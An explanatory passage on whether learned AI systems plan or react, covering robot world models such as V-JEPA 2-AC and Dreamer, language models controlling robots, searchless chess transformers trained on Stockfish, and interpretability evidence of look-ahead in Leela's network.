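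π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks from its training data, but its success rate is 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a new robot. In one test it folded shirts with a pair of industrial arms that were longer and heavier than the arms in its folding data, and succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, managed 80.6 per cent by remote control. Ai and colleagues warn that the amount of training data makes it hard to establish which tasks are really new.

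The system can also use two other networks. One generates the next subtask in words, such as "open the fridge door". The other, an image generator that Ai and colleagues call a lightweight world model, produces images of what the cameras should show a little later. It makes new images when the subtask changes or after four seconds. These images improved shirt folding, and they were critical when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the opposite task. This is look-ahead, since a predicted future shapes the robot's present movement, but it falls short of planning because the system generates one future and follows it without comparing it with others.

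### Predicting, acting once and predicting again

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a robot controller that does compare futures. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict a representation of hidden parts of each clip, meaning the activations that a copy of the network computes for those parts. Like MuZero, the network doesn't have to predict pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the position of every blade of grass.

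That network predicts video but has no information about a robot's actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze it and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms that people operated remotely. The videos weren't labeled by task or success, and some showed failures. V-JEPA 2-AC learned to use the current image, the gripper's position and an action to predict the representation of the image a quarter of a second later. Each action is seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in orientation and one for the gripper's opening.

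To use this world model, a person supplies an image of the goal. The controller then repeats this loop:

1. It samples 800 possible actions at random.
2. The world model predicts the representation that would follow each one.
3. The controller measures how far each prediction is from the representation of the goal image.
4. It keeps the actions with the smallest distances, samples new ones around them, and repeats the scoring. After ten rounds, it takes the average of the final distribution.
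5. The arm carries out that action, the camera takes a new image, and the loop starts again.

The quantity to minimise is

cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where P is the world model's prediction after T actions, s is the gripper's state, z represents the current image and z_goal the goal image. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. In an invented one-dimensional case, the gripper should end up 10 cm to the left. The first samples are 12, 9 and 3 cm to the left and 2 and 6 cm to the right. The best two are 12 and 9, so the next round samples around their average of 10.5.

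When T is larger than 1, the controller plans a sequence of actions but carries out only the first before planning again, a method known as model-predictive control. In the timed robot tests, T was 1, and each action could move the gripper at most about 13 cm. This still counts as planning, but only one step deep, like the player in the two-move game who compares the positions immediately after A and B.

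Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, an earlier vision-language-action model that accepts goal images, after fine-tuning Octo on the full set of robot recordings. Each figure below is the average of 20 trials.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
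| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The planner did better on every task that involved an object. Each figure comes from 20 trials, however, so the figures are imprecise. For example, the planner picked up and placed the box more often than it succeeded in the test of grasping alone. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of planning, since V-JEPA 2-AC had the advantage of a million hours of video, and Octo is much weaker than direct policies such as π0.7.

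Planning took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. A pick-and-place attempt has 18 steps, so the robot spends almost five minutes computing. Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. This took four minutes per action, or more than an hour per attempt, even with a tenth as many samples. The robot never completed a pick-and-place task using Cosmos.

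For pick-and-place, the researchers also supplied two intermediate images, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. The controller worked toward the first for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four. By supplying these images, the researchers did the long-range part of the planning themselves. A controller that looks one action ahead chooses an action that immediately makes the scene look more like the goal image, and reaching for the object may not do that.

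### How prediction errors compound

Longer plans would remove the need for intermediate images, but they are harder to make. As in chess, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Errors also accumulate, because the model predicts each step after the first from its own previous prediction.

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 98 per cent of the time, and that errors at different steps are independent. The chance that a whole prediction is right is then 0.98 multiplied by itself once for every step:

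| Steps predicted | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 25 | 60% |
| 50 | 36% |

The model would need 99.8 per cent accuracy per step to get all 50 steps right nine times out of ten. Real errors are usually a matter of degree, and some don't matter. A prediction that is 2 mm off is harmless while an arm crosses empty space, but the same error can determine whether the gripper catches the rim of a cup.

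Replanning after each action keeps predictions short, because a new image replaces the predicted one. In one V-JEPA 2-AC test, the correct movement was 10 cm, and the best-scoring movement went in the right direction but only about half as far. If each movement covered half the remaining distance, that distance would still shrink from 10 cm to 5 and then to 2.5. Replanning helps less when the right first action depends on something that happens much later, as when choosing which item to pack first so that everything fits, because the controller must then predict far ahead before it starts.

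Direct policies have a similar problem. A small mistake takes the arm into a position that the demonstrations rarely covered, where the next action is more likely to be wrong. Action chunks reduce this compounding, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models*. Over 500 movements, a policy that carries out 25 actions from each chunk makes 20 decisions instead of 500, so its mistakes have fewer chances to affect later decisions. But it can't respond to new images while a chunk is running.

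### Practising in imagined futures

The Dreamer systems, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2020, also learn a world model, but use it during training. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, real experience trains the world model, which then generates imagined sequences of hidden states, actions and rewards. Two further networks learn from these sequences: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. The critic's training target for an imagined state is

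V(t) = r(t) + γ × [(1 − λ) × v(t+1) + λ × V(t+1)]

Here r(t) is the predicted reward, v(t+1) is the critic's estimate for the next state, and V(t+1) is the target for that state, calculated from the rest of the imagined sequence. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ sets how much weight V(t+1) gets relative to v(t+1). With r(t) = 0, v(t+1) = 4, V(t+1) = 8, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the target is 0.9 × (2 + 4) = 5.4. A low λ gives more weight to the critic's estimate and less to distant imagined steps, where the world model's errors have had time to accumulate.

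Training makes actions more probable when their imagined results are good. It therefore compares alternatives across a very large number of imagined sequences. The trained agent runs the actor once to choose each action, without predicting further ahead. This is a form of background planning. AlphaGo Zero also trains its network on predicted futures, but it searches again before each move.

Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft entirely from recorded play. It practised in its world model without trying actions in the real game. This matters for robots because trial and error with real machines is slow and can be unsafe.

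An actor can learn behaviour that succeeds only because the world model is wrong, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls model exploitation. A planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC can also choose an action because of a prediction error, but the next camera image gives it a chance to recover. An actor may repeat an error thousands of times in imagination, and if it trains only on recordings, nothing corrects the error before the actor is deployed.

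V-JEPA 2-AC can pursue a new goal image without further training, whereas a Dreamer agent trained for one reward usually has to be trained again if the reward changes, unless the goal was one of its inputs. Outcome devaluation experiments measure the same difference in rats and mice.

### LeCun's case for two modes

Yann LeCun, a co-author of *V-JEPA 2* and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a capable agent needs to be able to both react and plan. LeCun (2022) proposed an architecture with six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, a cost module scores them, and an actor looks for good actions. There is also a short-term memory, and a configurator that adjusts the other modules for the current task. In Mode 1, the actor chooses an action directly from the estimated state. In Mode 2, it proposes sequences of actions,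 the world model predicts where they lead, and the actor revises them until the predicted cost is low.

LeCun (2023) compares the reactive and deliberate modes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2". An optimisation, unlike a single pass through a network, can continue until it finds a good answer, which matters most in unfamiliar situations. LeCun also proposes training the reactive mode on the results of the deliberate one, so that a practised skill no longer needs planning. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI, and that he regards large language models as a dead end.

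*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) presents a single model that works in both modes. It can output actions directly, or sample several actions and evaluate them with its learned world model. Planning with LeWAM was 32 times as fast as with earlier planners of the V-JEPA type, and raised success from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent on long tasks. It works partly because the model samples from a learned distribution of actions, which guides the search much as the policy network's priors guide AlphaZero's. Fast planning weakens one objection to LeCun's proposal, although more than half of the long tasks still failed.

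### The case for larger direct policies

Several companies are betting that direct policies will improve enough with more data to make a separate planner unnecessary. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes results from one of them, Generalist. Its GEN-1 model, trained on more than 500,000 hours of physical data, raised average success on several simple tasks from 64 to 99 per cent. The next model, GEN-1.5, learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl, although nobody had shown it either solution for this task.

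Li writes that the robot reasoned out these solutions. It may have, but a policy trained on half a million hours of handling objects has probably learned many ways of pushing and tipping things and could produce a suitable one without predicting its results.

Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model on household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56 per cent of trials, while a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 per cent.

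### Language models that control robots

A language model can supply the deliberate part by planning in words, as in Google's SayCan in 2022. When asked to clean up a spill, SayCan's language model would list steps such as fetching a rag and going to the spill, and other software turned the steps into movements. Williams notes that producing the movements was the greater obstacle.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can choose the gripper positions itself. Researchers tested it on RoboDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. In the experiments that *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) summarises, the model received camera images and gave one target position per call, without any robot training. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compares its success with that of specialised robot models, including DM0.5 and G0.5, which had the highest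 overall scores. The table shows the average and the results for four of the benchmark's five categories.

| | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |

OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 averaged 0.9 per cent. Astra's advantage in generalisation fits the idea that broad knowledge lets a model choose suitable actions in unfamiliar scenes. Its result on long tasks is more surprising, because planning in words should help most there. One likely reason is that errors from imprecise movements also compound. If a task has four stages and each succeeds 55 per cent of the time, only 9 per cent of attempts succeed overall.

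Results also vary widely between benchmarks. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports 76 per cent success for Astra on RoboTwin 2.0, another two-armed benchmark, and 19 per cent on one where the specialised policies had trained on demonstrations from the same type of robot.

An obvious remedy is to combine the two kinds of model. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a hybrid in which the vision-language-action model π0.5 supplied 85.6 per cent of the control steps and Astra generated or corrected the rest. Astra could change the target, prepare the gripper's contact with an object, or continue when the simulator signalled that the task was unfinished. Williams quotes researchers who expect one large model to do both jobs eventually, and others who doubt it because Astra pauses for seconds before a movement,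 reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot.

Language models have improved quickly since then. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) ranks models on an index that combines several benchmarks. In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which control robots by writing code, ranked first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. On real robots, the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Both top models score well above what their coding ability would predict, and Playground believes that their developers fine-tuned them for robots. If so, some of the improvement may come from better learned responses instead of better planning.

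By 1 December, a specialised model again led RoboDojo's simulation board, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). Manifold AI's WorldScapePolicy 2.5 reached 36 per cent, ahead of entries from OpenAI, Nvidia and Physical Intelligence. It is a world-action model. *ActProbe* (2026) explains that such models predict future camera images and actions together, so that the movements fit the predicted future. This is a form of look-ahead, but it is planning only if the system also generates several futures and chooses between them.

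## Chess played by a network that does not search

V-JEPA 2-AC spent 16 seconds planning each movement. A system can avoid such delays by working out the right action for every situation in advance and storing the answers. In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about whether this could work for robots, and one gave chess as an example of a problem too complex for it. Researchers have since used chess to test the idea on a large scale.

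### The dispute over universal plans

In 1987, planning programs usually took a starting state and a goal and produced one sequence of actions. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed a planner that receives only the goal and works out a reaction for every situation it can anticipate, which he called a universal plan. A robot that uses one repeatedly checks its situation and carries out the stored reaction, so an unexpected event leads to a different reaction.

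In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions, counted the possible plans, and argued that such a plan would usually be far too large. For example, a robot with three yes-or-no sensors can distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. If it only has to decide whether to move, a plan assigns "move" or "stay" to each situation, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible plans. Each additional sensor doubles the number of situations and squares the number of plans.

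The robot doesn't have to store its plan as a table. It could compute the answer with a circuit of logic gates, each of which combines two signals into one. With n sensors, a actions and g gates, there are at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

different circuits. The 16 is the number of kinds of two-input gate, and the rest counts the ways to connect them. Each circuit produces one plan, so if there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans need more gates. For a robot with ten sensors and one decision, circuits of up to 62 gates cover less than 4 per cent of the possible plans. The formula gives these minimum sizes for a typical plan:

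| Sensors | Situations | Gates needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 60 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 31,000 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | about 20 million |

Ginsberg thought chess was an especially bad case for universal plans. A human player can work out how to win the opponent's queen and leave the rest for later, but a universal plan needs an answer to every combination of moves, good or bad. Moving one piece by one square can change which move is best, so Ginsberg saw no reason to expect a compact rule for choosing moves. Ginsberg did not object to storing responses to likely situations, as long as the agent could stop and think when it met an unlikely one.

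### What a compact plan has to exploit

The count covers arbitrary functions, and most of those have no pattern. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) pointed out that the same argument would prove vision impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision works because images have structure, and Chapman expected the link between what an agent perceives and what it should do to have structure too.

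Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have 362,880 possible orders. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack it sees, and showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. It acts correctly in all of them with a control circuit of only 152 gates.

Blockhead can be so small because it ignores almost everything. Its visual system keeps a few markers on the image, such as on the block to copy, on a matching block elsewhere and on top of the pile covering that match. The circuit receives information only about the marked places. If the matching block is covered, Blockhead moves the top item of the pile to the table, whatever its letter, so a huge number of arrangements call for the same response. The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which does much of the computation and reads the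 blocks' positions directly from the simulation. The markers also act as a memory, so Blockhead's actions don't depend only on its current sensor readings.

Schoppers described a universal plan as a store of ready answers that uses more memory to save time in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989). He then disputed the estimate of plan size, which assumes that the sensors are independent, in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994). A world of N blocks has roughly N^N states, but the size of its universal plans grows only as N³. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N³ is 729. The plans stay small because their rules contain variables, so one rule about "whatever is on top of the block I need" can replace a separate rule for every pair of blocks.

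*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) proves that for some families of planning problems, no universal plan can be small, fast and certain to reach the goal whenever that is possible. Small and fast mean that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, doesn't collapse to a lower level, which most complexity theorists believe. If the plan could be any size, a gigantic decision tree would work, and if it could take any amount of time, a compact program could run a complete planner at every step and keep only the first action, roughly as a chess engine does. The theorem is about what happens as problems grow, so it doesn't determine how well a small, fast network can play on a board of 64 squares.

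### Training a network on Stockfish's answers

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much of the skill of a chess engine that searches can be stored in a network. They collected 10 million human games from Lichess, a chess website, and extracted about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in every position, the engine Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated how good the move was, which produced 15.3 billion estimates, called action-values. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days, or about 24 years, to compute them.

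Stockfish gives its scores in hundredths of a pawn, and Ruoss and colleagues converted each score c into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" converts the Stockfish engine's evaluations into win percentages, so an advantage of one pawn becomes 59 per cent and an advantage of three pawns 75 per cent. Its networks are transformers with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million weights. Each is trained to take a position and a move and give a probability to each of 128 equal bins between 0 and 100 per cent. If a network gave a 70 per cent probability to a bin at 60 and 30 per cent to a bin at 40, the move's expected value would be 54. During a game, the program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value, without searching through the opponent's replies.

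### How well the networks play

Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players and tested the players on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player found the whole sequence of moves. The players included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. They tested both with a tree search of 400 simulations, and then with each network output on its own. "Policy only" means playing the move the network rates most probable, and "value only" means evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the move that leads to the best one.

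| Player | Tree search in play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
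| Leela, value only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

The largest transformer solved nearly as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search. But it was 412 Elo points below its teacher, Stockfish, which gives it an expected score of about 9 per cent against Stockfish. It also failed 4.6 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 0.2 per cent for Stockfish. Leela's value network also beat it without a tree search. Comparisons between families of chess programs are rough because the programs differ in their training and in how much of a game's history they receive.

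In fast (blitz) games against humans on Lichess, the same transformer reached a rating of 2895. This can't be compared with its teacher's rating of 2711, which came from games against a different group of opponents. Against other programs on Lichess, the transformer was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network a chance to go wrong. Few people play against programs, so ratings from the two pools may not be comparable. Programs may also punish occasional mistakes more severely.

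The paper describes a rating of 2895 as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls. Apart from online blitz, they know of only one record of such a network playing a human. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network, playing without search, won 5–0 against a player rated above 2100.

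### Why memory is not enough

Chess games soon reach unfamiliar positions, where a player that relied only on stored answers would have none. In the test games, 14.7 per cent of the positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from the first moves. For the puzzles, 1.33 per cent of the starting positions did, or about 133 of 10,000. Even if the network solved all of those from memory, it also solved about 9,400 puzzles whose starting positions were not in the training data.

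The network is also too small to keep a separate record of each of the 15.3 billion values, since its 270 million weights amount to one weight for every 57 values. It must have found regularities that hold across many positions, as Chapman and Schoppers argued a compact plan would have to.

Those regularities don't hold everywhere. Ruoss and colleagues had their 9-million-weight network play Fischer random chess, in which the pieces on each player's back row start in a shuffled order. Its rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539, so it had clearly learned something narrower than how to play well from any legal position. They didn't report this test for the larger networks, which may cope better.

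### How much comparing the moves adds

The word "searchless" is slightly misleading. The strongest policy in the study, the action-value version, runs the network about 30 times per turn, once for each legal move, and compares the results. The network receives the current position and a move, and has to evaluate the move without being given the position that follows. Another version predicts the value of a position. It uses the rules of chess to produce the position after each legal move and picks the one that is worst for the opponent, which is planning one ply deep.

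A third version comes closest to a purely reactive policy. Ruoss and colleagues trained it only to predict Stockfish's preferred move, so it runs the network just once to choose a move. When they trained a small network of each type on 40 million examples, the action-value version was 252 Elo points stronger than this third version, and the state-value version was 264 points stronger. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the third version did worse mainly because its training data contained less information. Each example included the best move but not how much worse the other moves were.

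AlphaZero's network played 215 Elo points stronger when it used its value estimates to compare all legal moves than when it played its most probable move. For Leela's network, the gain was 126 points. A full tree search added another 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. Looking one move ahead therefore helped, but most of the benefit of search came from looking further.

### The weaknesses that needed workarounds

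The network receives the current position but not the moves that led to it. It therefore can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow either player to claim a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that sets the value of such a move to 50 per cent. The program still can't detect that an opponent can force a repetition several moves later.

The program sometimes failed to win games that were virtually won. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, and Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these to a 100 per cent chance of winning. A mate in three and a mate in five then looked equally good, so the program could start on one, switch to the other and make no progress. To fix this, they used Stockfish, which does search, to help finish some games. Whenever the network rated its top five moves above 99 per cent, the program checked them with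 Stockfish. If Stockfish's ratings agreed, the program played the move that Stockfish ranked highest of the five.

The network had no search to correct its tactical mistakes. Strong human players who reviewed its games found that it played aggressively and sacrificed pieces often, and they traced most of its losses against programs to a single blunder in each game. In one game its bishop captured a pawn at the edge of the board. The opponent advanced another pawn, which cut off the bishop's retreat, and took the bishop on the next turn. A search three plies beyond the capture would have shown the loss.

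Miłosz and colleagues measured how well a stronger Leela network, also playing without search, solves longer combinations. They used puzzles with a forced mate in one to five moves, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the forced mate. Longer puzzles give the network more chances to make a mistake, so part of the decline comes from their length. The last column divides each score by the score for mates one move shorter. This roughly estimates how often the network finds the first move, assuming the rest is as hard as a typical shorter puzzle.

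| Forced mate in | Whole puzzle solved | Estimated accuracy on first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75% |

The network still finds many moves that lead to a mate eight plies later, but its accuracy falls as the mate gets further away.

### Later networks

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes that stronger network, a chess transformer with 191 million weights. It was trained on Leela's self-play games, in which a search examined 600 positions for each move. Monroe and colleagues tested it against the networks from the 2024 study and fixed the rating of the largest at 2299 to put the ratings on a similar scale. The new network reached 2374 when run once per move. When it evaluated every legal move, it reached 2466, about level with AlphaZero's 2470 with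 search, and solved 97.2 per cent of the puzzles. The single run took less than a fiftieth of the computation that the older transformer needed for a move.

Much of this efficiency comes from building the structure of chess into the network. The 2024 transformer reads the board as one long line of squares, which puts opposite corners far apart even though a bishop can travel between them in one move. Chessformer adds a component that adjusts the connections between squares to suit each position, for example by linking a rook to the squares it could reach. In small test networks, this component added 83 Elo points over a simpler design and let a network match that design with about 60 per cent of the weights.

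The best network playing alone is still about 245 Elo points weaker than the 2024 teacher, which gives it an expected score of about 20 per cent against that teacher. Better networks also strengthen engines that search, so the standard for a network playing alone keeps rising. When Monroe and colleagues put the new network into the full Leela engine, the engine gained more than 100 Elo points over a version with an older network, and Leela beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

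Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the network beyond imitation. They point out that the search's visit counts show which moves were worth examining, and these are not always the best moves for a player that can't search. The training games also contain positions that a player with search reaches, while a weaker player without search reaches different ones. The team therefore had the network play itself without search and learn from the outcomes. After 2,000 training steps, their highest-rated version had gained 17 Elo points (±8) and solved almost one percentage point more puzzles.

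Another copy of the network, trained only on puzzles, had a higher puzzle accuracy (96.8 per cent, against 93.9) but a rating 258 points lower. One likely reason is that a puzzle always contains a winning combination, while most positions in a game don't, and a player that always tries for one will make unsound moves. High puzzle scores are therefore weak evidence of general skill at chess.

### Whether imitating a search amounts to planning

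Stockfish planned when it produced the training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that their transformer learned to approximate Stockfish's search-based method of estimating values, and that large transformers can approximate algorithms and are more than statistical pattern recognisers. The results show that the network approximates Stockfish's answers, but it could do so by a different method. It might, for instance, weigh thousands of patterns, such as an exposed king or an undefended piece, without representing any future move.

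The paper's experiments with the number of layers leave open whether the network searches internally or only recognises patterns. Among networks with equal numbers of weights, those with 8 or more layers solved about 80 per cent of the puzzles, while those with 2 or 4 layers solved between 40 and 55 per cent. Successive layers could carry out successive steps of a search, as the paper suggests, but more layers also help a network recognise complicated patterns. Measuring playing strength can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have looked inside a Leela network.

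Recognition can also succeed where search struggles. A fortress is a defensive position that the stronger side can never break down, and a search that stops after 30 plies can't show that the defence would hold for another 30. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that in one such position, an earlier Leela transformer found the only drawing move and correctly evaluated the position as a draw.

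A stored policy does not improve with extra time, however, and Ginsberg regarded the ability to do better by thinking longer as the mark of cognitive behaviour. A search can also spend more effort on the moves that matter, while the network does the same amount of computation for every position. The two versions of Stockfish in the rating table used about the same total time per turn, but the one that could divide its time freely was rated 224 points higher than the one that had to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move.

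When Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish search ten times as long for each training label, a network with 9 million weights solved 83.3 per cent of the puzzles instead of 84.0. At that size, the quality of the labels did not limit the network's performance.

The network would need new training if the goal changed, as would a Dreamer agent trained for one reward. In the variant losing chess, for example, players try to get rid of all their pieces. A search program given the new rules could immediately find forced wins within its search depth, even if it evaluated other positions poorly, while the network would still favour moves that win at ordinary chess.

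## Looking ahead inside the chess network Leela

Researchers have studied the network of Leela Chess Zero to find out whether a chess network that plays well without search represents future moves. They leave out the engine's tree search and examine a single forward pass, in which the network assigns a probability to each legal move.

### Sixty-four squares as tokens

Most of these experiments use a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, and each token keeps its own list of 768 activations from the first layer to the last. At the start, a square's list contains little more than information about which piece stands there and which squares a piece could reach from it.

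Squares exchange information through attention heads. Each layer has 24 heads, and each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. Each weight sets how much information one square takes from another. A feed-forward step then processes each square separately before the next layer begins.

In its last step, the network scores each move using only the activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Monroe and colleagues argue that this design makes the network easier to interpret, because researchers can attribute activations and attention to particular squares. It also gives researchers a place to look for future moves. Since the network uses h4's activations to score an immediate rook move to h4, those activations may also contain information about playing that move later. The design doesn't guarantee this, but experiments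 can test it.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues illustrate their experiments in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* with a short puzzle. White's knight jumps to g6 and checks the black king on h8. White's queen covers g8, so the king can't escape there, and Black has to take the knight with the pawn from h7. That opens the file in front of the king, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 to give checkmate. Papers on Leela count each player's move separately, so the knight's jump is the first move, the pawn's capture the second and the rook's checkmate the third.

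Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that a network would struggle to solve by simple cues. They filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles with a tiny network of 390,000 weights, discarding any puzzle where it gave more than 10 per cent probability to any of the moves the player had to find. Of the rest, they kept only those where Leela's network gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent and the tiny network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so each remaining puzzle had one clear line of play to look for.

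The filtering left 22,500 puzzles, 2.5 per cent of the original set, and they are unusual positions. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The figure was 47 per cent before filtering.

### Changing one square at a time

Activation patching needs a second version of each position, nearly identical to the first, in which the winning move fails. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes to each board, such as an extra pawn or a piece on a different square. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10 per cent but barely affected the tiny network, then used the one that affected it least. In the example, the altered board has a piece on h6 that blocks the rook's path from h4 to the king, so the knight sacrifice no longer leads to mate.

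The researchers then patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect as a fall in the log-odds of the correct move,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability the network gives that move. In the early layers of the example, patching h6 had the largest effect, since the two boards differ there. In the late layers it was g6, the square from which the network reads the knight move's score. Both results follow from the design. But in the middle layers the most important square was h4, which is the same on both boards and which the rook won't reach until the third move.

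The same pattern held across the 22,500 puzzles. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the roughly 61 squares other than the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves. These maximum effects averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

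Jenner and colleagues found no comparable sign of the opponent's reply. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that deleting the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### How the information reaches the first move

Information on h4 can affect the knight's move only if it reaches g6 or the square the knight leaves. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn, and one head, L12H12 in layer 12, had a much larger effect than any other. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

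Setting that one attention weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, equivalent to the move's probability falling from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so general damage is unlikely to explain the effect. The connection clearly matters in some puzzles, but the network works without it in most.

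Other heads appear to compute the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They took puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move and blocked information leaving that move's target square, but only in heads for the type of piece that would land there. For example, if a rook would land on h4, they blocked the rook heads. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

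Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move. It takes the activations h of the first move's target square t and of a candidate square y, and calculates

score(y) = h(y)ᵀ M h(t)

where M is a table of numbers learned in training. The square with the highest score is the probe's prediction, so in the example it should pick h4 when given g6. After layer 12 it picked the correct square in 92 per cent of puzzles held back from its training. The same kind of probe managed 15 per cent on a network with random weights, so most of the information comes from what Leela's network learned to compute. The puzzles favour the probe, since each has a single forced continuation that Leela also finds.

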